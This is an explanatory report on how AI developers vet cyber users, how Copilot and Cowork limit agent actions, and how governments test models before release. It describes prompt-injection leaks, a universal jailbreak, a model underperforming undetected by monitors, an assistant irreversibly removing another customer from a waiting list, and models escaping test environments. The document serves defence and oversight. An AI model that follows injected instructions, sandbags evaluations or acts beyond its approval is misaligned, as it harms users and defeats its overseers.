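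### OpenAI, from an ID check to Daybreak

OpenAI began its scheme as a pilot on 5 February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). Companies could request access for a whole team. According to Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, individuals verified themselves online with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more access tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted access to depend on clear criteria that software could increasingly apply, because it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

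The current levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August. Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development.

| Level | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Specialist cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
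| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue therefore has no effect on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI is working on extending it to Astra, but for now Blue users who want fewer refusals have to use an older or smaller model.

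The two levels also differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Such work includes building a chain of exploits or getting round a login. Blue removes the outer filters, but Sol's training still makes it refuse these requests.

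Those percentages measure willingness more than skill. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length, so a Blue account could still be valuable to an attacker.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or for a particular API project, a separate workspace for software that calls the model. The project cannot be the organisation's default one. A company can therefore keep a public chatbot on standard safeguards while its security team works with looser ones. After the administrator enables access, Codex users must turn on a switch themselves. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

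Individual users need a paid plan and at least one hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is signing in. The key's secret cannot leave the device, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply. Organisations have their own onboarding process, and in May OpenAI let them attest that their staff already used phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page cannot capture.

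The checks can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and told the users to apply again. That suggests some of the original approvals were unsound, although OpenAI has not explained the fault.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme began with a single level. On 2 September, Anthropic emailed a company called Fintable, agreeing to stop blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation's defences) and bug bounty work (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). On 6 October, it divided the programme into three tiers and added its Mythos models, which it had mostly reserved for members of Project Glasswing, its scheme for defenders of critical software.

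| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
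| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

New applicants who want help with penetration testing must now qualify for Red Team Access. Existing members keep their access to the older models. In July, when there was only one level of access, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said applicants would get a decision within about two business days.

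The evidence Anthropic requires depends on the applicant. An individual must show a physical photo ID and describe the work, and may also have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team must prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that is at least a year old. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide proof of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

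Account security requirements get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant sign-in, accounts on the organisation's domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic relies largely on organisations to attest that they have these controls, although its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until certain settings are correct.

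From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer accept static or long-lived API keys, the secret codes that programs use to reach a model. Until then, Defense users may keep keys that expire within seven days. Anthropic recommends moving to Workload Identity Federation, which gives programs short-lived credentials instead of a permanent secret that someone could steal.

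No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also bans any request with a stated malicious purpose, though this rule will mostly catch people who carelessly reveal their intent.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems of this kind and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most of these operators. Anthropic has not said which agencies take part or whether they can veto an applicant. It says Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

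### When the platform is the customer

These programmes assume that the developer knows its customer. In an embedded assistant, the customer it knows may be the platform operator.

In spring 2026, a Copilot user wanted to apply to Anthropic's programme because of blocks on Claude Opus 4.7, but the form asked for an Anthropic organisation ID, which the user did not have. In the GitHub community discussion *github copilot organization id for Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, another user, Gitious, explained that Copilot's requests reach Anthropic through GitHub, so "the customer Anthropic sees is GitHub, not you", and suggested opening an account with Anthropic directly. Nobody from GitHub replied in the thread, but the explanation fits the way Copilot works.

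Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, had the same trouble. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable in Cursor. Anthropic's form had sent the developer back to Cursor, which had no application process. A Cursor employee replied that the company was working on one and would offer it first to Enterprise teams.

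A copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that customers could apply for fewer restrictions by 26 June. In August, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, an administrator put the security staff into a group and applied on the group's behalf. Anthropic, whose agreement was with the customer, made the decision. Cursor checked for an answer every two hours. The administrator could then turn on less restricted versions of three Opus models for that group alone. Requests to those versions were not covered by Cursor's zero-retention protection. A staff reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a later forum thread, confirmed that customers on individual plans still could not apply.

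Anthropic now offers a general version of this route for Defense and Red Team Access. The customer asks the platform for an enrolment link, signs in to Anthropic's portal and connects the two accounts. Enrolment links expire quickly and are available only on platforms that support the programme. GitHub does not appear to have published an enrolment page for Copilot.

Some Copilot users may have a workaround, because Copilot CLI can connect to a customer's own model provider. In July, Anthropic told people who use their own key on a platform to apply directly. But the programme is phasing out API keys, which this arrangement usually requires, so the workaround may not last much longer.

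OpenAI is stricter about access through other companies' products. In April, it warned of limits on access through third-party platforms, where it may know less about who is making a request and why. Its Daybreak terms forbid customers from reselling the access, embedding it in a product or passing it to outside users. Daybreak works in ChatGPT and Codex, through OpenAI's API and on Amazon Bedrock. A programmer who picks GPT-6.2 Astra in Copilot presumably gets standard safeguards, even if their employer has Red approval.

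### Why a platform cannot share its approval

A platform cannot pass one check and then extend fewer restrictions to all its customers. That would be simpler, but it would let a criminal bypass vetting by buying a subscription.

Anthropic calls any product that lets customers prompt the model an "unconstrained product", except for narrower designs it can approve. A code editor with a chat window is an unconstrained product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these. Linking accounts avoids this problem because Anthropic checks each customer and the platform only passes on the result.

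A company can sell security work in two ways. It can run a managed service, in which its own staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Or it can build a constrained product, which customers use for defence without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic began accepting applications for constrained products after October, at the Defense level only. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

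Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested patch cannot ask for an exploit instead. A list of unfixed flaws would still help an attacker, so the seller also has to make sure customers scan only their own code.

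OpenAI makes a similar exception for selected security companies. According to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, can use Daybreak in their products and client work while keeping control of the model.

### A small testing firm applies

Suppose the invoicing firm from earlier hires a penetration-testing company with six employees. Four are testers, and two of those hold recognised certificates. They write their tools on a coding platform that offers Claude and has the rules Cursor had in August.

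The testers first need the platform's Enterprise plan, which a company of six might not otherwise buy. The owner then gets an enrolment link and applies for Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts applications only from its developer console or a Claude Enterprise organisation, so the company may also need an Anthropic account with billing, even though its testers will work elsewhere.

An established testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. This company has neither. It must instead show all of the following:

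- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

It barely qualifies, and would not have if one of the certified testers had resigned the month before. The owner also has to attest to the background checks and the other Red Team controls. A large bank will already have most of these controls, but a company whose testers use their own laptops will have to buy equipment and change how they work.

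While it waits, the company should receive Defense Access, for which it also qualifies. This lets it confirm a reported flaw in its own systems, but not attack the invoicing firm's website. Attacking the website requires Red Team Access and, because the site belongs to a client, a second approval as a managed service. The second review is meant to take about a week. Anthropic lets a company apply for it once it holds any tier, so the two reviews could overlap, but the company should still allow at least two weeks, and probably more given the backlog.

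Anthropic wants the testing firm itself to apply, so the client can't speed things up by applying in its place. Anthropic's published rules also don't make clear whether a managed service may run through another company's coding platform. The owner would be wise to ask before promising the client a date.

Using Claude Code directly would remove the need to pay for the platform's plan and link accounts. Everything else would stay the same, since most of the burden comes from attacking someone else's systems.

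### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting makes some accounts much more valuable to steal. A thief who took over a Red account would get a model that completes 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, instead of one that refuses nearly all of them.

Hardware keys protect well against the usual kind of theft, in which a fake page collects a password. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from other kinds of theft. In the case Anthropic described in September, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. Under the current Defense Access rules, it would have stopped working within seven days. Neither measure does much against malware on a computer where the user has already signed in. Anthropic's device rules for the higher tiers address that danger, but Anthropic does not list them for Defense Access, the tier open to individuals working on their own machines.

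An insider can abuse the access without stealing anything. Seat limits reduce the number of people who could do this, and in the two higher tiers a company may add only members of the team it named in its application. If the company exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's console, every workspace loses the access until the company is back within the limit. On a Team plan, however, every user gets Defense Access, including people who do no security work.

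Background checks can find a criminal record, but they can't predict whether someone will later develop a grudge. Anthropic asks the organisation to confirm that somebody with authority approves each test, but does not ask to approve the tests itself. This confirmation will not stop a dishonest tester from going outside the contract. Vetting at least gives investigators a name, and the programme normally requires data retention so that they have records to examine.

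### Early-career researchers and other countries

A self-taught 20-year-old with no employer can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which cover work such as malware analysis and, at Anthropic, independent bug bounty work within the tier's limits. But neither company accepts individual applications for the level that covers exploit development. Employers want applicants who already have experience in exploit development, and a beginner without a job will find it harder to gain that experience with the best tools.

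The companies can reply that a 20-year-old criminal has no track record either, and would find their less restricted models just as useful. An approved firm can also add junior staff to its named team without each of them holding a certificate. These are reasonable answers for people who have found a job, but supervised access through universities or training laboratories would be better for the rest. Anthropic already accepts universities as organisations, although a student group would have to meet the same evidence rules as anyone else.

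The companies that choose which defenders get access also profit from selling to them, which raises larger questions of fairness. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's published evidence lists improve on lobbying because a small firm can now see what it needs to provide. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check.

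Access also varies by country. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and Anthropic considers the risk that someone could divert an organisation's access or force the organisation to hand it over. After Anthropic suspended its Mythos and Fable models in June, the US government first cleared Mythos 5 for a defined set of American organisations, according to Cyber Security News. Defenders elsewhere had to wait, although attackers could reach their networks as easily as American networks.

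The programmes admit some foreign organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos Preview. Products that return only patches or alerts could be offered in more countries at lower risk, which would help a foreign hospital fix its software. They would be less useful to a foreign grid operator that wants to rehearse a serious attack on its own systems, because it would still need the highest tier of access and would have to explain its work and that need in a review that involves the US government.

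## How can a platform limit what the assistant does?

Unlike filters, monitoring and vetting, limits on an agent's actions don't depend on judging what the user is trying to do. If an agent has no password for the payroll database, it can't read the payroll, whether the request came from an honest programmer, a thief using the programmer's account or an instruction hidden in an email. The platform operator and the customer set most of these limits, because they run the repositories and mailboxes that the agent works in.

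### GitHub's cloud agent, control by control

Take the invoice job again, in which a programmer assigns Copilot's cloud agent an issue about wrong dates for customers in Japan.

Only people with write access to a repository can start GitHub's coding agent, and GitHub never shows the agent comments from anyone else. GitHub doesn't promise the same for the text of the issue itself, so a maintainer should read a stranger's issue closely before assigning it to the agent. GitHub filters out hidden text, such as HTML comments, which a web page doesn't display, but the filter doesn't remove visible instructions.

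GitHub runs its Copilot agent on a temporary machine and destroys the machine when the session ends, so nothing left behind by one job can affect the next. The agent can use only the passwords and keys that an administrator has added to GitHub's separate Copilot environment, not those the firm has stored for its other automated jobs. The isolation doesn't protect the repository itself, because the agent can read the code it is working on, including any password left in a file.

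By default, GitHub uses a firewall to limit the addresses that its Copilot agent can contact. The standard list of approved addresses covers GitHub's own services and the public registries from which programmers download ready-made components. If the firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it, so that a reviewer can investigate any unfamiliar address.

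An organisation's owner can force the firewall on for every repository, add internal addresses, and stop repository administrators from adding their own. GitHub introduced these settings in April (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, each repository's administrator decides whether the firewall is on. Copilot's code review feature has its own firewall settings, which the owner has to tighten separately.

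The firewall has large gaps. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data, or the setup steps a customer has configured for the machine. GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass it. The firewall would also let the agent download a malicious component from an approved registry.

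GitHub Copilot's agent can send changes to only one branch, and it can't run Git commands directly. GitHub usually creates a new branch for the job, but if somebody calls on Copilot in an existing pull request, the agent can change that request's branch, which may hold a colleague's unfinished work. Any branch protections the firm has set still apply.

**Human approval.** The agent opens its pull request as a draft and can't mark it ready, approve it or merge it. The programmer who asked for the work can't approve it either, so they can't use the agent to get around a rule that two people must agree to each change. In a repository without such a rule, the programmer can merge the agent's change without anyone else's approval.

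GitHub also doesn't run workflows, the automated jobs that build, test or publish software, until someone with write access has reviewed the agent's code and clicked a button to run them. A workflow may have access to secrets that the agent lacks, so running one on unreviewed code could undo the agent's isolation. Administrators can let workflows run automatically, which saves time but removes the check.

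**Scans of generated code.** Before the agent finishes, GitHub's CodeQL tool checks the new code for security mistakes. Another check compares newly added components with a database of malware and serious known flaws, and a third searches for exposed passwords and keys. Copilot's code review feature then checks the code again, and the agent tries to fix any problems found. All of these checks are on by default and need no extra licence, but an administrator can disable any of them.

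GitHub now also runs the three security scans on work by outside agents such as Claude and Codex. In *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, the company credits the scans with preventing "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. That seems a modest number for a site of GitHub's size, and it doesn't show how many problems the scans missed.

The scans are also poorly suited to detecting misuse, because they search for flaws that would expose the customer, and a program written to attack someone else may have none.

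Administrators can read the agent's session logs and a record of its activity, as well as the signed, co-authored changes in the repository. These records show only which account was used, so if a thief used a programmer's account, the activity will be recorded under the programmer's name.

### An office assistant with the user's permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot's Cowork feature can search a mailbox, write documents, send messages and book meetings. It became generally available on 16 June 2026, according to Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*.

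GitHub confines its cloud agent to one repository, but Cowork can open any email or online file that its user can open, even if the task needs only one. Collab365 therefore urges administrators to clean up old sharing links and forgotten sites. An employee may never have noticed that a folder of salary records was open to the whole company, but an agent searching for "pay" would find it.

Microsoft calls the approval prompt Cowork's primary safety mechanism. Before sending an email or posting in Teams, Cowork pauses and shows a preview. For medium- and high-risk actions, the prompt also shows the risk level. The user can approve the action once, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions for the rest of the conversation.

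Suppose an employee asks Cowork to email 30 customers about unpaid invoices. After approving the first three messages, the employee chooses "Don't ask again". If the twelfth customer's file contains a hidden instruction that gets past Microsoft's filters, Cowork could put confidential information in the next email without anyone seeing a preview. The waiver applies only to that conversation, but one conversation can include a lot of work.

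Approval also applies more to what Cowork does than to what it reads, and the list of actions that need approval can have gaps. In May, Willison (2026) described in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how a type of message that needed no approval could leak a user's files.

Some limits hold even if the user approves every prompt without reading it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* states that Cowork can't delete files in an employer's online storage, read encrypted files or open files stored on the user's device.

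The other main controls work as follows.

| Control | How it works | What people can change | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Cowork | Administrators must enable usage-based billing before anyone can use it | Administrators can exclude particular users and turn off individual models | What an approved user asks it to do |
| Web browsing | Cowork uses Microsoft Edge on the user's device, with the user's existing sign-ins | Microsoft lets administrators turn browsing off or restrict it to certain sites, some of them view-only | Harmful text on a permitted site |
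| Plugins and custom skills | Plugins add outside services; skills are instructions that users write for Cowork | Administrators choose which plugins staff can get | Microsoft does not check users' own skills |
| Sensitivity labels | A new Word, PowerPoint or Outlook item inherits the highest-priority label among its sources | Users can replace an inherited label | Source files that nobody labelled |
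| Audit log | Microsoft records prompts, responses and the company files that Cowork opened | Administrators can search the records | Harm that happens before anyone looks |

Cowork launched without data loss prevention, which applies a company's rules about where sensitive information may go. According to Collab365, this control was still "coming soon" in June. Browser tasks are an exception because they follow the rules the company already applies in Edge.

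According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need human approval by default, but the person who builds an agent can alter that. A careless builder could therefore remove a safeguard that colleagues assume is there. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI may deny some requests instead of asking the user, which makes sense for actions so risky that a hurried click shouldn't be enough to approve them.

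### A prompt injection flaw and its repair

Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request and the material it is working on in one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. An assistant summarising an email may follow a command in that email.

In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at the security company Varonis had found and named SearchLeak. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) explains that an attacker could have obtained emails, meeting details, private files and security codes if the victim clicked once on a malicious link. *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) adds that the flaw exposed anything else the victim could open in Microsoft 365.

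Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Varonis published the details. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists it as fully mitigated, with no known exploitation and nothing for customers to install. The company rated it Critical, but its numerical score was 6.5 out of 10, partly because the attacker needed a user to click and could read data but not change it.

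Microsoft's repair of the Copilot flaw protected every customer at once, which is an advantage of hosted assistants, but customers had to rely on Microsoft to make it. Limiting Copilot to the user's own permissions kept the attacker out of other people's files but didn't protect the victim's. An approval prompt for sending email might not have helped either, because the flaw leaked what Copilot could read. A company could have reduced the potential damage by giving each employee access to fewer files.

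Prompt injection remains unsolved after the SearchLeak fix. Microsoft runs classifiers at several points in Microsoft 365 Copilot to detect hidden instructions, but like any classifier they can miss some. In its guide to Cowork for personal accounts, Microsoft still warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and tells users they are responsible for what it does.

Since the summer, Microsoft has also tried to keep such instructions from reaching the assistant. A Microsoft notice from July describes a mail filter, on by default for eligible customers, that treats prompt injection as a form of phishing and quarantines messages it flags with high confidence. Administrators can also set a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the company. Petri's *Microsoft Brings Copilot Cowork to General Availability with New Compliance Controls*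 reports this rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, so it may not cover Cowork.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares the mail filter with the rule and recommends using both. The filter stops a bad message before it reaches the mailbox, but only customers with a particular security plan get it. The rule also works on messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, but someone in customer service, whose email comes almost entirely from outside, would lose much of the benefit of having an assistant. Neither measure deals with instructions in shared documents or on web pages.

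### What six cybersecurity agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting small and expanding an agent's access gradually. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

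An agent with broad permissions can let people do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. In one of their invented examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

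Several of the guidance's recommendations would have prevented this:

- Give each agent the minimum access that its task requires.
- Keep agents where they can't write to logs.
- Hold any request to delete logs until a human has approved it.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys so that records show which agent acted. They also recommend replacing permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done.

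The agencies say that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. Their examples of such actions include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting important records.

GitHub's cloud agent follows much of this advice. It runs on a temporary machine, works on a single branch and leaves merging to a human. Cowork is harder to reconcile with the advice because it has all of its user's access. A finance director's Cowork can read the finance director's files even when the task is to book a meeting room. Much of a typical company's email is also sensitive, and a strict reading of the agencies' guidance would keep agents away from it. The guidance is not binding, and many companies will probably decide that the convenience is worth the risk.

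The agencies acknowledge that agents are hard to supervise because they can act faster than people can follow, and their logs can be so long and repetitive that important events are difficult to find. Isolation can also fail, since models have sometimes escaped from their test environments. Until security practices mature, the agencies advise planning for agents to behave unexpectedly and prioritizing reversibility over efficiency.

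A seemingly harmless task can go wrong even when nobody attacks the assistant. In August, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The gym's system evidently let one customer's assistant change another customer's place, so a permission check there would probably have prevented the removal.

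### When the attacker owns the machine

All these controls depend on the person or company setting them wanting to prevent harm. Copilot CLI's permission prompt gives a programmer at the invoicing firm a chance to stop a dangerous command, but a criminal using the tool can simply approve the command, or avoid the prompts by granting every permission at the start.

The cloud agent's firewall works only in GitHub's hosted environment, so it doesn't limit Copilot CLI on a user's own computer. Copilot CLI users who connect their own model provider don't have to sign in to GitHub. If they don't, GitHub has no account to suspend. Employers can restrict what employees install on company laptops, but those restrictions don't cover a criminal's own computer.

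A hosted agent limits an attacker somewhat more. The attacker could turn off the firewall by creating a repository and becoming its administrator. But GitHub would still own the machine, keep the logs and be able to close the account, so the cloud agent is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

The attackers in both of Anthropic's 2025 cases used Claude Code, which can also run on the user's own computer. Sandboxes and approval prompts there mainly protect the computer's owner, who in these cases was the attacker. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer's filters and usage review still apply. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids these safeguards too.

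The victim's own access limits still work in that case. If the invoicing firm gives each employee and agent access to only a few systems, an intruder who steals one account can at first reach only that account's systems, whichever model the intruder uses.

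## What does government testing before release examine?

Before a company releases a powerful model, government testers may examine it in two ways. In a capability test, they measure what the model can do with its safeguards reduced or removed. In a safeguard test, they try to get past the protections on the version the public will use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI do most of this work, and both depend on companies agreeing to take part.

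### Why one test cannot replace the other

Testers switch off the filters for a capability test because refusals can make a very skilled model look weak. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra would write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw can be exploited. The model completed 2.4% of the requests with standard safeguards and 92% with the looser Daybreak Blue settings for vetted defenders.

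The higher figure, however, does not measure how hard an unvetted attacker would have to work to get the same help. Only a safeguard test can measure that, but finding a jailbreak is not enough to show that an attacker would get useful help. A jailbreak may get a model to attempt a forbidden task but impair it too much to succeed. When outside testers looked for jailbreaks of Astra, OpenAI therefore assessed what each one unlocked and then how much of the model's skill remained.

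A hypothetical example shows how the two results combine. Suppose model A can complete 5% of a set of serious attacks, and an attacker gets past its safeguards half the time. Model B can complete 80%, but the attacker gets past its safeguards only 5% of the time. The attacker succeeds in 2.5% of attempts with A and 4% with B, so B is more dangerous despite its much better safeguards. If someone finds a jailbreak that always works, the success rate rises to 5% for A and 80% for B.

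Capability tests are also reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected by the company's monitors. Researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring in those tests, so the finding is better evidence that Astra can do this than that it tends to. Even so, a low score from a very capable model is weaker evidence than before that it lacks the tested ability.

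### CAISI's agreements

CAISI grew out of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who confirmed that both were still in effect.

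NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government can evaluate models before release and reassess them afterwards, as CAISI did with Fable 5 following its suspension in June. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, which presumably lets testers use what the government knows about real attacks without revealing it.

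By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST did not list the models or give results, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations dealt with cyberattacks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes CAISI's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI has published some work, including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and a joint evaluation with UK AISI of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The public can therefore read more about CAISI's view of some Chinese models than of the American models in Copilot's menu.

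The agreements are voluntary. One advantage is that a company that trusts the testers may be more willing to give them a version of its model without safeguards. But a voluntary scheme can do little about a developer that declines testing because it expects a bad result.

### UK AISI's parallel role

UK AISI also gets its access through voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Shepparton News notes. The UK government describes AISI's job as independent testing before and after deployment, partly to find weaknesses in safeguards. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers to test capabilities.

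According to AISI, the two governments jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, both before deployment. AISI also tests the monitors that developers use to watch their own agents. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguard testing the same day that CAISI announced its agreement with the company.

### The June order

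On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for testing in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

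The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. CAISI's existing evaluations may feed into those assessments. The order calls for benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities, which are a form of capability testing, but Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) found that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

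Officials spent two months turning the order into a detailed framework, then decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who were briefed on White House meetings on 4 August and spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model would be stored securely, only certain employees could access it, and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible, which makes the findings more relevant to what customers will get but leaves less time to fix problems.

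The framework excludes open-weight models, even before their release, when a test could do the most good. A rule about access before release suits a company that can still hold a model back, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, and the government will share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). There is a fair case for keeping the test questions secret, because a model's training data may include the flaws used in a public benchmark. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was probably due in part to flaws it had seen in training.

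That argument is much weaker for the procedure, and the order does not classify the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. On 9 September, a coalition of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A company choosing a model for its programmers currently can't easily find out whether the government reviewed that model, let alone what the review found.

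### The September accord and its auditors

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord is voluntary too, and at first it had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

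| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an auditor from outside the company, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in basic company standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table before any auditing took place.

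The accord also has a different emphasis from the June order. The White House says the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This applies mainly to agents that exceed their task, and much less to customers who ask for help with an attack.

Microsoft, which operates GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not sign the accord, but the developers of most of the models in those products did. Their pledge is voluntary, which limits how far it binds them.

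### What the published tests found

In spring 2026, for example, UK AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of GPT-5.5. The model's pass rate on expert-level tasks was 19 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. To test the safeguards, AISI's experts tried to make the model answer a set of malicious cyber requests supplied by OpenAI. They found a universal jailbreak that worked on every request in the set, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent.

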